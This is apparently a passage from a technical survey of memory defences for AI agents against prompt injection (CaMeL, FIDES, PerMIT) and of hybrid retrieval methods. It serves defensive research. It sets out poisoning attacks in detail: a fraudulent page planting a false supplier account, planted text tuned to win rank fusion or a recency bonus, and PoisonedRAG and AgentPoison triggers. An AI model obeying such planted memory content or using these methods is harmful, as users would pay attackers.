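Willison (2025) explains CaMeL, DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which others. If an address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted and can refuse to send anything there or ask the user first. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies that decide this, which Willison thinks is too much to ask of ordinary users.

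Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible about what may enter the planning model's context. It hides a tool result in a variable only if adding the result to the agent's context would lower that context's trust level. It also labels each value by its type, because some types give an attacker more room than others. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text can contain any instruction.

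In one example, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The reader answers yes or no, and the agent reads that answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it. Hostile text in the emails can add an unwanted meeting to the calendar, but it cannot make the agent send an email.

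Typed fields give less protection when the harmful content has the expected type. A field that accepts only digits would reject the sentence "Pay this supplier first and tell nobody" but accept a harmful number such as 907.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They reported that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. Without an attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. It completed 37.5% when it had to obey similar policies, and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

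CaMeL and FIDES protect a single task more than memory across sessions. The interpreter's record of where a value came from is lost when the task ends, unless the software saves it with the memory and restores it later. According to Das and colleagues, systems commonly put retrieved memories in the system prompt, which models learn to trust, so defences that examine tool outputs don't apply to them. Tracking within one session failed in Louck's tests because it treated the memory store as trusted, but Jiang and colleagues note that this doesn't show that every system of this type would fail.

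### PerMIT: one agent that acts and one reader that searches

PerMIT extends the same design to persistent memory. It trusts only what the user types and exact values the user has confirmed. It treats all tool outputs as untrusted, including error messages. It also treats anything the user pastes as untrusted, which addresses one of Willison's concerns.

The protected agent plans, chooses tools and revises its plans as it learns more. It can read trusted memory but not untrusted memory. A separate reader, which has no tools, searches the untrusted entries. These entries stay outside the reader's own context too. It writes small programs that search the store piece by piece, so the store can be larger than any context window. The reader must copy values word for word and name the entry each one came from. Ordinary software then checks the format and confirms that the entry exists.

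The agent uses memory through seven operations.

| Operation | What it does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a note the agent composed | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Looks up an entry | The text if the entry is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory for a value | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader summarize untrusted memory in a set format | A handle to the summary, which stays untrusted |
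| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Asks for approval of an exact value for a named tool | The decision and, after approval, a trusted copy it can read |
| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

A fill request returns the same kind of handle whether the reader found one value, several or none. Otherwise, an attacker who could make searches succeed or fail could use that to signal to the agent.

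The agent can read its own notes but can't treat them as permission to act. To use a sensitive tool, such as one for payments, it must supply a value that exactly matches something the user typed or has confirmed for that tool. If it supplies a handle instead, the software always stops for confirmation, even if the value behind the handle matches a trusted one.

### Paying both suppliers

With PerMIT, the attack on the two suppliers would go as follows.

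1. The user types that Alder's account ends in 318. The software saves this as trusted.
2. The assistant opens Birch's email and, some time later, the fraudulent page. The software saves both as untrusted. The agent receives only handles, which it can use to show the user the delivery times without reading the page.
3. A month later the user types a request to pay Alder £400 and Birch £250.
4. The agent recalls Alder's account, reads 318 and makes the payment. The user typed all the values, so the software asks nothing. The claim that Alder has changed banks stays in the untrusted store.
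5. The agent finds no trusted account for Birch, so it sends a fill request for one and receives a handle.
6. The agent passes the handle to the payment tool, and the software stops for confirmation. It lists the candidates, 552 and 907, as unverified. For the selected one, it displays the exact value, the tool, the user's request and information about the source.
7. If the user rejects the value, no payment takes place. If the user accepts 552, the software makes a trusted copy for use with the payment tool and pays Birch. If the user accepts 907, the software pays the attacker.

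The fraudulent page could not change the agent's plan or affect Alder's payment. It could only put a wrong number in front of the user, and the outcome depends on whether the user notices the error.

The details on the screen therefore matter a great deal. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the only verified information is that the value came from a tool and is untrusted, which is true of both numbers for Birch. The screen also describes the source, but marks the description as unverified. A builder could add facts that the software has checked, such as the web address it fetched or the verified address of an email's sender. Hostile text might also lead the reader to return only 907, so listing every stored account for Birch is safer than showing only the one the reader returns.

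The fourth step has its own weakness, because if Alder really has changed banks, the assistant will pay the old account without notifying the user.

### What the two guarantees promise

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. One of them, Action Integrity, means that the user typed or approved every value that reaches a sensitive tool, exactly as displayed and for that tool. The proof assumes that a user who approves a value intends that tool to use it.

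Reasoning Integrity concerns the agent's plans. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same trusted memory, with the same typed requests and the same random choices. The untrusted content may differ completely. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the full record of what the software displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is everything the agent did. If the displays and decisions are the same, the agent's behaviour is the same. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something on the screen. An investigator can start from the log of displays and decisions without working out the model's internal reasoning.

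A computer checked both single-user proofs in the language Lean, and they hold for sessions of any length and any strategy the agent might follow. It did not fully check the parts of the system that handle batches of values or share memories. The proofs also describe a model of the software, and a real program can have a gap that the model doesn't, as the unmarked email search showed.

An approval covers more than a user might expect because it applies to a value and a tool, without being tied to a purpose, a date or the other details of the payment. The amount must also be one the user has typed or approved for payments, but it need not be the amount the user meant to pay Birch. Once the user has approved account 552, the agent could pay another supplier's bill into it by mistake, even a year later, without asking again. The agent can also read approved values, and in the basic version it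 may then include them in a web search. Two approvals may be harmless separately but harmful together, and nobody reviews the combination. Jiang and colleagues leave these problems to future versions.

### Sharing approvals

Users who need the same facts could save effort by relying on each other's checks. In PerMIT, an approval also counts as an endorsement of the entry, with one endorsement per person. When an entry has N endorsements for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves.

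A rejection freezes the entry's progress and opens a dispute rather than deleting the entry, because otherwise an attacker could remove good entries by rejecting them. The next eligible users who need the entry form a panel to decide the dispute. In the tested version, N is 10 and the panel has up to 31 members. Twenty acceptances restore the entry and 12 rejections remove it.

The chance that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt is at most

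(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of the k − s honest panel members accept it)

q is the chance that an honest reviewer spots the poison, f is the number of identities the attacker controls, and s is how many of those can sit on the panel. The panel has k members, of whom m must accept. With q = 0.6, f = 2 and s = 1, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, and the second is about 0.0083, for a total of roughly 0.9%. Nearly all the risk comes from the panel, so better reviewers would reduce it a lot, but requiring more endorsements would barely help.

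No attack strategy exceeded the limit in five billion simulated attempts, but the simulated reviewers had fixed error rates. Reviewers that are copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the risk. An attacker who controls ten eligible identities can supply all the endorsements alone.

Jiang and colleagues also let groups of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge about telecom support on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The researchers submitted 12 planted instructions, and none became community-confirmed. With the knowledge from 90 agents, a new agent's average score on other telecom tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5's score, already 0.96, hardly changed. Sharing everything without the community filter gave higher scores for all three models, so the filter seems to have discarded useful knowledge.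 In a similar experiment with banking tasks, the researchers found no benefit from sharing.

The method suits facts that many people can check, such as how to fix a phone's settings. It is less suited to an account number for Birch, because a dozen strangers who accept the number may know no more about it than the user does.

### PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo test

Jiang and colleagues replaced the memory system in the Trojan Hippo test with PerMIT and compared several gates. One gate accepted everything, and an ideal one always decided correctly. The others used a language model to decide, either the agent's own model or a small Qwen model with 2 or 4 billion parameters.

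The table compares these with defences for a memory that searches past text. Each cell again gives average utility, the harmonic mean and attack success, in percent. The "auditor" is a language model that checks each retrieved entry separately.

| Defence | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 / 54 / 80 | 86 / 82 / 0 | 99 / 99 / 20 | 73 / 67 / 10 |
| Save only the user's messages | 63 / 40 / 0 | 81 / 24 / 0 | 87 / 66 / 0 | 62 / 0 / 0 |
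| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 32 / 0 / 0 | 51 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 0 / 0 | 48 / 0 / 0 |
| Block sending after untrusted content | 48 / 0 / 0 | 47 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 0 / 0 |
| A-MemGuard | 66 / 51 / 70 | 61 / 34 / 0 | 84 / 83 / 25 | 73 / 69 / 15 |
| Auditor | 68 / 55 / 0 | 72 / 53 / 0 | 92 / 91 / 0 | 72 / 64 / 5 |
| PerMIT, accepts everything | 91 / 90 / 10 | 97 / 96 / 0 | 89 / 86 / 0 | 93 / 91 / 10 |
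| PerMIT, ideal decisions | 91 / 90 / 0 | 97 / 96 / 0 | 89 / 86 / 0 | 93 / 91 / 0 |
| PerMIT, agent's own model decides | 91 / 89 / 0 | 93 / 90 / 0 | 83 / 79 / 0 | 88 / 87 / 0 |
| PerMIT, 2-billion Qwen decides | 78 / 67 / 0 | 87 / 80 / 0 | 79 / 73 / 0 | 83 / 77 / 0 |
| PerMIT, 4-billion Qwen decides | 71 / 50 / 0 | 83 / 77 / 0 | 84 / 80 / 0 | 84 / 78 / 0 |

Each rate is based on twenty cases, so 10% means two successful attacks. A defence that fails against 14% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all twenty. One cell has too few cases to distinguish a perfect gate from one with that failure rate, or even from the gate that accepts everything. Across the four models, 4 of 80 attacks succeeded with the gate that accepts everything, and none of 240 succeeded with the three gates run by language models. This suggests that the checks help, but the evidence is weaker than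 240 independent cases would provide, because related cases recur in every cell.

The clearest security result is for Kimi-K2.5, where attacks succeeded in 16 of 20 cases without a defence and in 2 of 20 with the gate that accepts everything. Most of the protection in this test evidently came from keeping the text away from the agent, because an attack still had to make the reader return the attacker's address. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without a defence, so its results can't be used to judge PerMIT.

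PerMIT's main advantage over the simple defences here is utility. Saving only the user's messages also stopped every attack with this memory system, but it made some kinds of task nearly impossible. PerMIT kept all seven kinds working with every gate. Part of its lead may come from a better reader. It scored higher than the undefended memory for three of the four models, and a gate cannot improve a search. A fair test of how much the gate reduces utility would compare PerMIT with the same reader without a gate.

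Automated gates also rejected legitimate values. The agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of them, and the small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better, so a builder should test a verifier with the agent it will serve.

An attacker could also write text for the verifier. Das and colleagues tuned their emails to each defence, but Jiang and colleagues did not search for text that would persuade the models at the gate, which they list as an open question. Their simulated attackers adapted only by changing how they used the sharing system. So far, the zeros for automated gates apply only to attacks that were not written to persuade the verifier. A plain false account number would need hardly any tuning, for the same reason that it gets past a content filter.

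### When the next step depends on the page

Strict isolation works best when the user's request already determines the steps. For example, "Pay Birch £250" is missing only the account number. But in many web tasks, the steps change along the way. A shop may require a login before checkout, or a bank may email a one-time code.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks, covering shopping, work on GitHub and everyday errands, in which the agent has to change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from an outside source. With CaMeL as the defence, four models completed none of the tasks, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, three of the models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%. CaMeL writes its program before it has seen any page, so it cannot add a step that only the page reveals. Older benchmarks rarely exposed this problem. According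 to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning.

The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents otherwise kept stopping. This removed one of CaMeL's ways of handling untrusted values, so the result is a fair measure of an assistant that works unattended but may underrate one whose user is available to confirm actions.

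PerMIT can change its plans, but only based on trusted or confirmed information. If a page has an instruction to log in first, the user can approve that instruction for the agent to read. The agent then reads the page's own words, so an approved instruction can influence it like any other. Jiang and colleagues did not run PerMIT on AgentDyn, so nobody knows how many AgentDyn tasks it would complete or how many approvals they would need.

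A fixed list of next steps offers a compromise. In FIDES, the reader can choose from options written by the builder, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, and the agent acts on the choice without reading the page. A shopping assistant's list could contain "log in", "enter the code" and "stop and ask". Hostile text could still make the reader choose wrongly, so the builder has to include only options that would be tolerable at the wrong moment.

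## Choosing a search method: embeddings, keywords or both

Whichever model reads the memory store, a search first has to pick a handful of entries out of hundreds or thousands. If it misses the email with Birch's account number, the assistant can't pay Birch, however well the labels and the quarantine work. The search method also affects how easily an attacker can get a planted entry retrieved.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

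Dense retrieval usually ranks entries by the cosine similarity between the query's embedding, the vector q, and each entry's embedding, the vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives a similarity that depends only on the angle between them. In an example with two numbers per vector, if q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If d is (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

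Suppose the user asks "Who moves our pallets?" and the store contains the entry "Birch Freight collects from the warehouse on Tuesdays". The two sentences share no words, so a keyword search gives the entry a score of zero. An embedding model is trained on large amounts of text in which words like "pallets", "freight" and "warehouse" often appear together, so it should give the two sentences vectors that are fairly close to each other.

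A vector for a whole session works less well, because the other remarks dilute the one relevant remark. Lysenstøen (2026) measured this on LoCoMo in *Training-Free Lexical—Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval*. With the best of six embedding models, averaging the vectors of all the turns in a session put a correct session first for 43% of questions. Scoring each session by its closest turn, a method from an earlier paper called Nano-Memory, raised this to 66%. The gap was widest for the longest sessions. A builder whose embedding search does badly should check whether it averages turn vectors before giving up on embeddings.

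### Keywords and BM25

BM25 adds up a score for each word t of the query that occurs in the entry d:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the entry, |d| is the entry's length in words, and L is the average length of all entries. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. The factor idf(t), short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. A common version is

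idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of entries and n is the number that contain t.

Suppose the user asks "Which supplier's account ends in 552?" and the right answer is Birch. The entries for Alder's and Birch's accounts are almost the same sentence, and embeddings capture topics much better than digits, so Alder's entry may look just as close to the question as Birch's. In a store of 1,000 entries, if 200 contain "account" and only Birch's contains "552", the idf of "account" is 1.6 and that of "552" is 6.5. In an entry of average length that contains a word once, the rest of the formula equals 1, so the word adds its idf to the entry's score. Birch's entry therefore gets 6.5 points for "552", and every other entry gets none for it.

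Repeating a word has a limited effect. With k₁ at 1.2, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 37.5%, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 2.2 times the idf. Longer entries are penalized, so a word that occurs once in an entry of twice the average length contributes only 71% of its idf.

BM25 compares whole words, so if the entry contained the full number 20417552, a search for 552 would miss it. A store full of account and invoice numbers may also need a search for parts of words.

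Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian (2026) report in *AgentIR* that they made an easy mistake when implementing the formula. They stored f already divided by the length of the entry, although the formula itself corrects for length. This reduced a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.24 to 0.03 on a collection of financial questions. A search with this fault still returns results, so an audit should compare its rankings with those of an established implementation.

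### Combining the two searches

BM25 scores have no upper limit, while cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so adding them directly would let BM25 dominate. Weighted score fusion first puts both on the same scale:

score(d) = α × z(BM25) + (1 − α) × z(cosine)

The software calculates z by subtracting the average score of all the candidates from each candidate's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation. The weight α runs from 0 for embeddings alone to 1 for keywords alone.

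Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions in the two lists:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

An entry's score is the sum of 1/(k + rank) over the lists in which it appears. The constant k is usually 60 and does not depend on the number of results returned. First place in a list adds 1/61, or 0.0164, and tenth place adds 1/70, or 0.0143. Because this difference is small, appearing in both lists matters far more than a high place in one. An entry that comes 50th in both lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and ranks above an entry that comes first in one list and is missing from the other.

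Rank fusion needs no tuning, but it ignores how much better one entry matched than the next. In Lysenstøen's tests on LoCoMo, rank fusion put a correct session first for 71.8% of questions, and weighted fusion did so for 75.2%. The best weight (α) was 0.40, but any value from 0.25 to 0.50 gave more than 73%, so the weight doesn't have to be exact.

Many search systems then use another model, called a reranker, to reorder the top results. Lysenstøen tried a popular reranker trained on web searches, and it lowered the share of questions with a correct session ranked first from 70.1% to 63.3%. This was one reranker in one configuration, but the result is a good reason to test a reranker on real memory queries before using it.

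### How much hybrid search improves recall

Published comparisons reach different conclusions about whether hybrid search is worth having. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in answer quality in *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size*. They stored each question and reply from LongMemEval as one entry and gave the retrieved entries to a model with 8 billion parameters. On a sample of 100 questions, adding BM25 to an embedding search raised the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 36.5 to 44.2.

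Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, found a much smaller benefit from hybrid search on the same benchmark. Their system answered 95.2% of questions correctly with hybrid search, 94.0% with embeddings alone and 93.4% with keywords alone. If they used all 500 questions, the 1.2-point gap between hybrid search and embeddings amounts to six questions. They ran each version once, so the difference could easily be chance.

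*FluctlightDB* (Ganesh S, 2026) found that hybrid search and embeddings alone tied on the LoCoMo benchmark. Yuan and colleagues found that BM25 alone did best on the same benchmark, and that leaving out the embeddings raised the share of questions with a correct result in the top five by 8.9 percentage points.

*Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It runs the same searches over users' original messages and over summaries of them written by LightMem, a system that compresses conversations before saving them. The searches used 444 LongMemEval questions, and the rows below are for MiniLM, a small embedding model.

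| Study | Test | Measure | Embeddings | Keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LongMemEval, exchanges | Answer F1 | 36.5 | Not tested | 44.2 |
| Zhu and Wu | LongMemEval, repeated searches | Answer accuracy | 94.0% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LongMemEval, sessions | Recall@5 | 88.6% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LongMemEval, sessions | Answer accuracy | 23.6% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
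| Zhou and colleagues | LongMemEval, original messages | Answer accuracy | 67.3% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LongMemEval, summaries | Answer accuracy | 70.7% | 58.1% | 66.7% |
| Lysenstøen | LongMemEval, sessions | Recall@1 | 56.8% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Lysenstøen | LoCoMo, sessions | Correct session first | 66.4% | 64.0% | 75.2% |
| Ganesh S | LoCoMo, top 50 results | Recall | 90.3% | Not tested | 90.2% |

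Results are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different models, questions and scoring methods. Hybrid search came first in most rows and lost by a clear margin only on summaries.

In *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026), embedding search found 57% of the needed evidence on LoCoMo in its top five results, while a window of recent turns, a graph of entities and a set of summaries each found 0.5% or less. A window of 16 turns could hardly have found something from many sessions earlier, so the result mainly shows that a long history needs a search over its original text. It doesn't settle the choice between embeddings and keywords, because Cherif did not test keyword search, which might have done as well.

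### Which questions benefit

About 90% of the gain that Liu and colleagues found came from 30 of their 100 questions. F1 rose from 36.3 to 63.0 on the 16 questions about facts that the user had later updated, and from 57.9 to 76.9 on the 14 about something the user had said in a single session. Scores fell slightly on questions that drew on several sessions and on questions about the assistant's own replies.

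Liu and colleagues attribute the gain on updated facts to words that the question shares with the entry, such as a job title or a place. Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because the outdated statement usually contains much the same words and BM25 ignores dates. Presumably the keyword search returned both statements more often, and the model then chose the later one.

Lysenstøen's results on LoCoMo show in more detail that the search methods have the same different strengths. The table gives the share of questions for which a correct session ranked first.

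| Type of question | Number | Keywords | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs several facts | 281 | 43.4% | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| About time | 321 | 58.3% | 70.4% | 74.5% |
| Needs one fact | 841 | 71.2% | 71.6% | 81.0% |
| Needs outside knowledge | 89 | 37.1% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| Trick question | 446 | 72.6% | 64.6% | 79.6% |

Embeddings did much better than keywords on questions that connect several facts or depend on time, but worse on trick questions. Combining the two was best for every question type except one, where it trailed the best method by about one question.

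Choosing a search method for each type of question would have helped only slightly in Yuan and colleagues' test on LongMemEval. The best method did differ by type, but even a system that always knew the type would have answered 26.6% of questions correctly, compared with 25.4% for the best single method, which combined rank fusion with a bonus for recent entries. Keywords did best on questions about time, the opposite of Lysenstøen's finding on LoCoMo, so a rule learned from one set of conversations may fail on another.

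### Original messages or summaries

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding BM25 to MiniLM raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on original messages and lowered it by 4 points on summaries. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the drop in recall was. BM25 alone did 10.6 points worse on summaries than on messages. A likely reason is that a summary replaces the user's words with the summarizer's, so a later question has fewer words to match.

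A stronger embedding model reduced the need for keywords. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, accuracy on original messages was 77.7% without BM25 and 77.0% with it. The best result on messages, 78.8%, came from SPLADE-v3, a keyword search method. It uses a language model to weight each word and add related words that the text doesn't contain, so it can also match some paraphrases.

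Lysenstøen found a similar pattern on LoCoMo, where BM25 added 17.2 points to the weakest of six embedding models and 8.8 to the strongest. Differences in model strength may also explain part of the conflict with Yuan and colleagues, who found embeddings useless on the same conversations. They used BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters, while Lysenstøen's strongest model has about 335 million. The method of scoring sessions could matter too. When Lysenstøen combined BM25 with averaged session vectors, a correct session came first for 66.6% of questions, hardly better than the 64.0% for BM25 alone.

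Summaries lose facts, and no search method can recover what the summarizer left out. When Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search and gave the model exactly the messages that contained the evidence, it answered 89.0% of questions correctly. When they gave it summaries of those messages instead, it answered 77.7% correctly.

Summaries still work better when space is short, because more of them fit. With about 330 tokens of retrieved text per question, summaries scored an average of 5.5 points higher than original messages across 11 search methods. At about 935 tokens, the messages scored 1 point higher. Few assistants today have so little room for retrieved text.

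A system can also search summaries and then read the originals. *APDMem* (Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses hybrid search with rank fusion to find promising session summaries. The model can then open a list of key facts, notes on each turn or the original messages. With GPT-4.1, the system correctly answered 87.8% of LongMemEval questions, and 82.6% when the researchers removed its access to the original messages. It opened an average of 3.7 of about 48 sessions per question. For an agent that reads web pages, opening an original can expose the model to hostile text, so this design needs the same isolation as any other search over untrusted entries.

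### How many entries to return

Hybrid search mostly improves the order of the results, and the order matters less as the search returns more of them. In Lysenstøen's tests with the strongest embedding model, adding keywords raised the share of correct first results by 8.8 percentage points but recall in the top five by only 3.1. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with MiniLM on original messages, hybrid search raised accuracy by about 8 points when the search returned three or five messages, and by 4.5 points when it returned ten. Ganesh S found a tie, but with 50 results returned, both methods had already found about 90% of the evidence.

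Returning more entries nearly always raises recall. With a different search method, Ganesh S found 72.6% of the evidence in the top five results and 96.8% in the top 150. Accuracy also rises, but only up to a point. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, it kept rising as the number of retrieved messages increased from 3 to 10, or the number of summaries from 3 to 20. But when the model got all of the user's messages, about 18,800 tokens, it answered only 60.8% of questions correctly, compared with 67.3% when it got the ten messages that MiniLM found.

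Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit got better answers from a full history than from a memory store, but their store held only extracted facts, and a different model read the history. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict this one. A full history can give better answers than a poor set of notes and still give worse answers than ten well-chosen original messages.

Extra entries can include an outdated version of a fact or a similar fact about somebody else, and the model may overlook the right entry among them. They can also lead it to answer when it should say that it doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues tested a model on 30 questions whose answers were not in the history. When the search covered the summaries, the model correctly declined to answer 50% of these questions with MiniLM and 33% with MiniLM and BM25 together. When it received only the entries linked to marked evidence,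 which most of these questions lack, it declined 80%.

A top-k search always returns k entries, even if none is relevant. If the user asks for the account of a supplier the assistant has never dealt with, the search will still return Alder's and Birch's. A minimum score can help, but it has to apply to the BM25 or cosine scores, because rank fusion gives the top entry in a list the same 0.0164 however well it matches the query.

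### The model that searches and reads

The studies with the largest and smallest gains on LongMemEval also used very different reader models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model had to answer from one set of results. Zhu and Wu used GPT-5.6-sol, which could search again with other words, filter by date or speaker, and open the original text. If a search for "pallets" misses, such a model can try "freight", so it can make up for much of the weakness of a single search method. Even an unranked search for exact strings gave 93.6% accuracy in Zhu and Wu's system.

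Fu and colleagues found that the choice of model that searches affects accuracy considerably. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the final answer throughout and changed only the search model. Accuracy was 79.8% when GPT-4.1-mini searched and 86.8% when GPT-4.1 did, a larger gap than most of those between search methods in the table above.

Good recall also doesn't guarantee good answers. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, hybrid search found 93% of the needed sessions in its top five results, but GPT-4o-mini answered only 25% of questions correctly under strict marking. Switching from keywords to hybrid search improved recall by 2 points and accuracy by 0.2 points, or one question in 500. A builder with results like these should improve how the model reads the sessions before changing the search.

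### The cost in time

Embedding the query takes nearly all of the time in a hybrid search. On an ordinary processor, Yuan and colleagues measured 52 milliseconds for embedding and 0.4 milliseconds for the BM25 keyword search. Leaving out the embeddings made searches on LoCoMo 132 times faster.

They also built a router that runs BM25 first and skips the embeddings if the top score is at least 10% higher than the second. On LongMemEval, the router skipped them for 63% of questions, which reduced the average time from 53 to 20 milliseconds with no measurable loss of accuracy.

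Whether the extra search time matters depends on the agent. Twenty hybrid searches run one after another would add about a second to a step. That won't matter for an assistant that pays a few invoices a week, and the answers in Zhu and Wu's tests already took between 6 and 21 seconds each.

For such an assistant, a sensible starting point is hybrid search over the original text, with rank fusion and about ten results. Keyword search suits the names and numbers in its questions, but users also paraphrase, which embeddings handle better. The builder should then compare all three methods on real questions from the agent's work, because published results vary widely with the setting.

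### What hybrid search does to planted text

None of the comparisons above included an attacker, but the rank fusion formula shows what one would have to do. Suppose the user asks "What is Birch Freight's account number?" The attacker could use a program to find a string of odd words whose vector lies very close to the question's. The string would come first in the embedding list but would be missing from the keyword list because it shares no words with the question. The attacker could also simply copy the question and add a false answer.

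| Entry | Rank by embeddings | Rank by keywords | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text tuned only to the embeddings | 1 | Absent | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Birch's genuine email | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| Planted text that copies the question | 1 | 1 | 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328 |

The text tuned to the embeddings scores far below the genuine email. To rank above it, the text would also have to reach the top four of the keyword list. The text that copies the question does rank above the email, and its author doesn't need to know anything about the embedding model.

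The attacker's tuned text doesn't have to rank first, however, because the model reads everything the search returns. If each list has 50 entries, any entry that appears in both will outrank the tuned text, so ten such entries are enough to keep it out of the top ten. Rank fusion gives the least protection when the user paraphrases, which is also when the system most needs embeddings. Few entries then share the question's words, so the lists overlap less and the tuned text may well reach the top ten.

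Weighted score fusion protects even less against text tuned to one search, because it sets no fixed limit on what a single list can contribute. For example, if α is 0.4, tuned text with a z of 4 by embeddings and −0.5 by keywords would score 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 4, or 2.2. It would beat a genuine entry with a z of 1.5 on both, which would score 1.5. These values are invented, but they show how the method with the better recall in Lysenstøen's tests could be easier to attack.

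Neither kind of fusion helps against text that matches the question in both meaning and wording. The false entry "Birch Freight's account ends in 907" matches both without any tuning, because it differs from the true entry only in the number. BM25 limits how much repeating a word raises the score, but this doesn't stop an attacker who copies the question, since every word in it counts after appearing once. It also penalizes length, which would lower the score of a long web page, but the assistant usually saves a short note.

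Additions to the basic formula can make matters worse. Yuan and colleagues add a bonus of up to 0.005 for recent entries, which shrinks with a time constant of 30 days:

score(d) = RRF(d) + 0.005 × e^(−age in days / 30)

They describe the bonus as a tie-breaker that never overrides a high-confidence match, but it can, because fused scores are so close together. Suppose the assistant saved Birch's email on 17 March and the fraudulent page on 2 April, and the user asks for the payment on 2 May. If the email comes first in both lists and the page second, then with the bonus added the email scores 0.0328 + 0.0011 = 0.0339 and the page scores 0.0323 + 0.0018 = 0.0341. The page's false number ranks first only because the page is 16 days newer.

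The router that skips embeddings has a similar weakness. Planted text that repeats the user's question would often win the keyword search by more than 10%. The router would treat that margin as high confidence and return only the keyword results, so the planted text would not need to rank well in the embedding search.

### Earlier attacks on retrieval

The idea of writing text to target the search as well as the model comes from attacks on document collections. In *PoisonedRAG*, published in 2024, Zou, Geng and colleagues built each planted passage from two parts, one to make the search return the passage and one to make the model give the attacker's answer. When the attacker couldn't inspect the embedding model, the first part was just the question. Planting five passages per question in a collection of millions gave a success rate of about 90%.

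The experiments used embedding searches over reference documents, so they don't measure the effect of hybrid search on an agent's memory. Still, an attack that copies the question should work at least as well against a keyword search.

*AgentPoison* (2024) attacked the memories and knowledge bases of agents, including one for driving and one for medical records. The attacker stores a few examples that contain a short trigger phrase. The attacker uses an optimization program to choose the phrase, so that any request containing it gets a vector close to those of the poisoned entries and far from those of ordinary ones. On average, over 80% of attacks succeeded with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, and the agents did their normal work almost as well as before.

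This attack also targeted embedding searches. Keyword search wouldn't necessarily stop it, even though the trigger exploits the embedding space, because the same phrase appears in both the request and the poisoned entries. If the phrase's words are rare, BM25 will give them a high weight. The attacker's larger difficulty is getting the phrase into the user's request, which a fraudulent web page can't normally do. A false account number doesn't need a trigger phrase, since an ordinary question about Birch is enough to retrieve it.

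Retrieval rates from agents under attack, such as those in *MemoryDojo*, don't show the effect of the search method alone, because the systems also differ in what they save. Measuring that effect would require keeping the store fixed and changing only the search method, as Zhou and colleagues did for recall. The experiment should include both plain false statements and text tuned to each method, and report how often the genuine entry still reaches the model.

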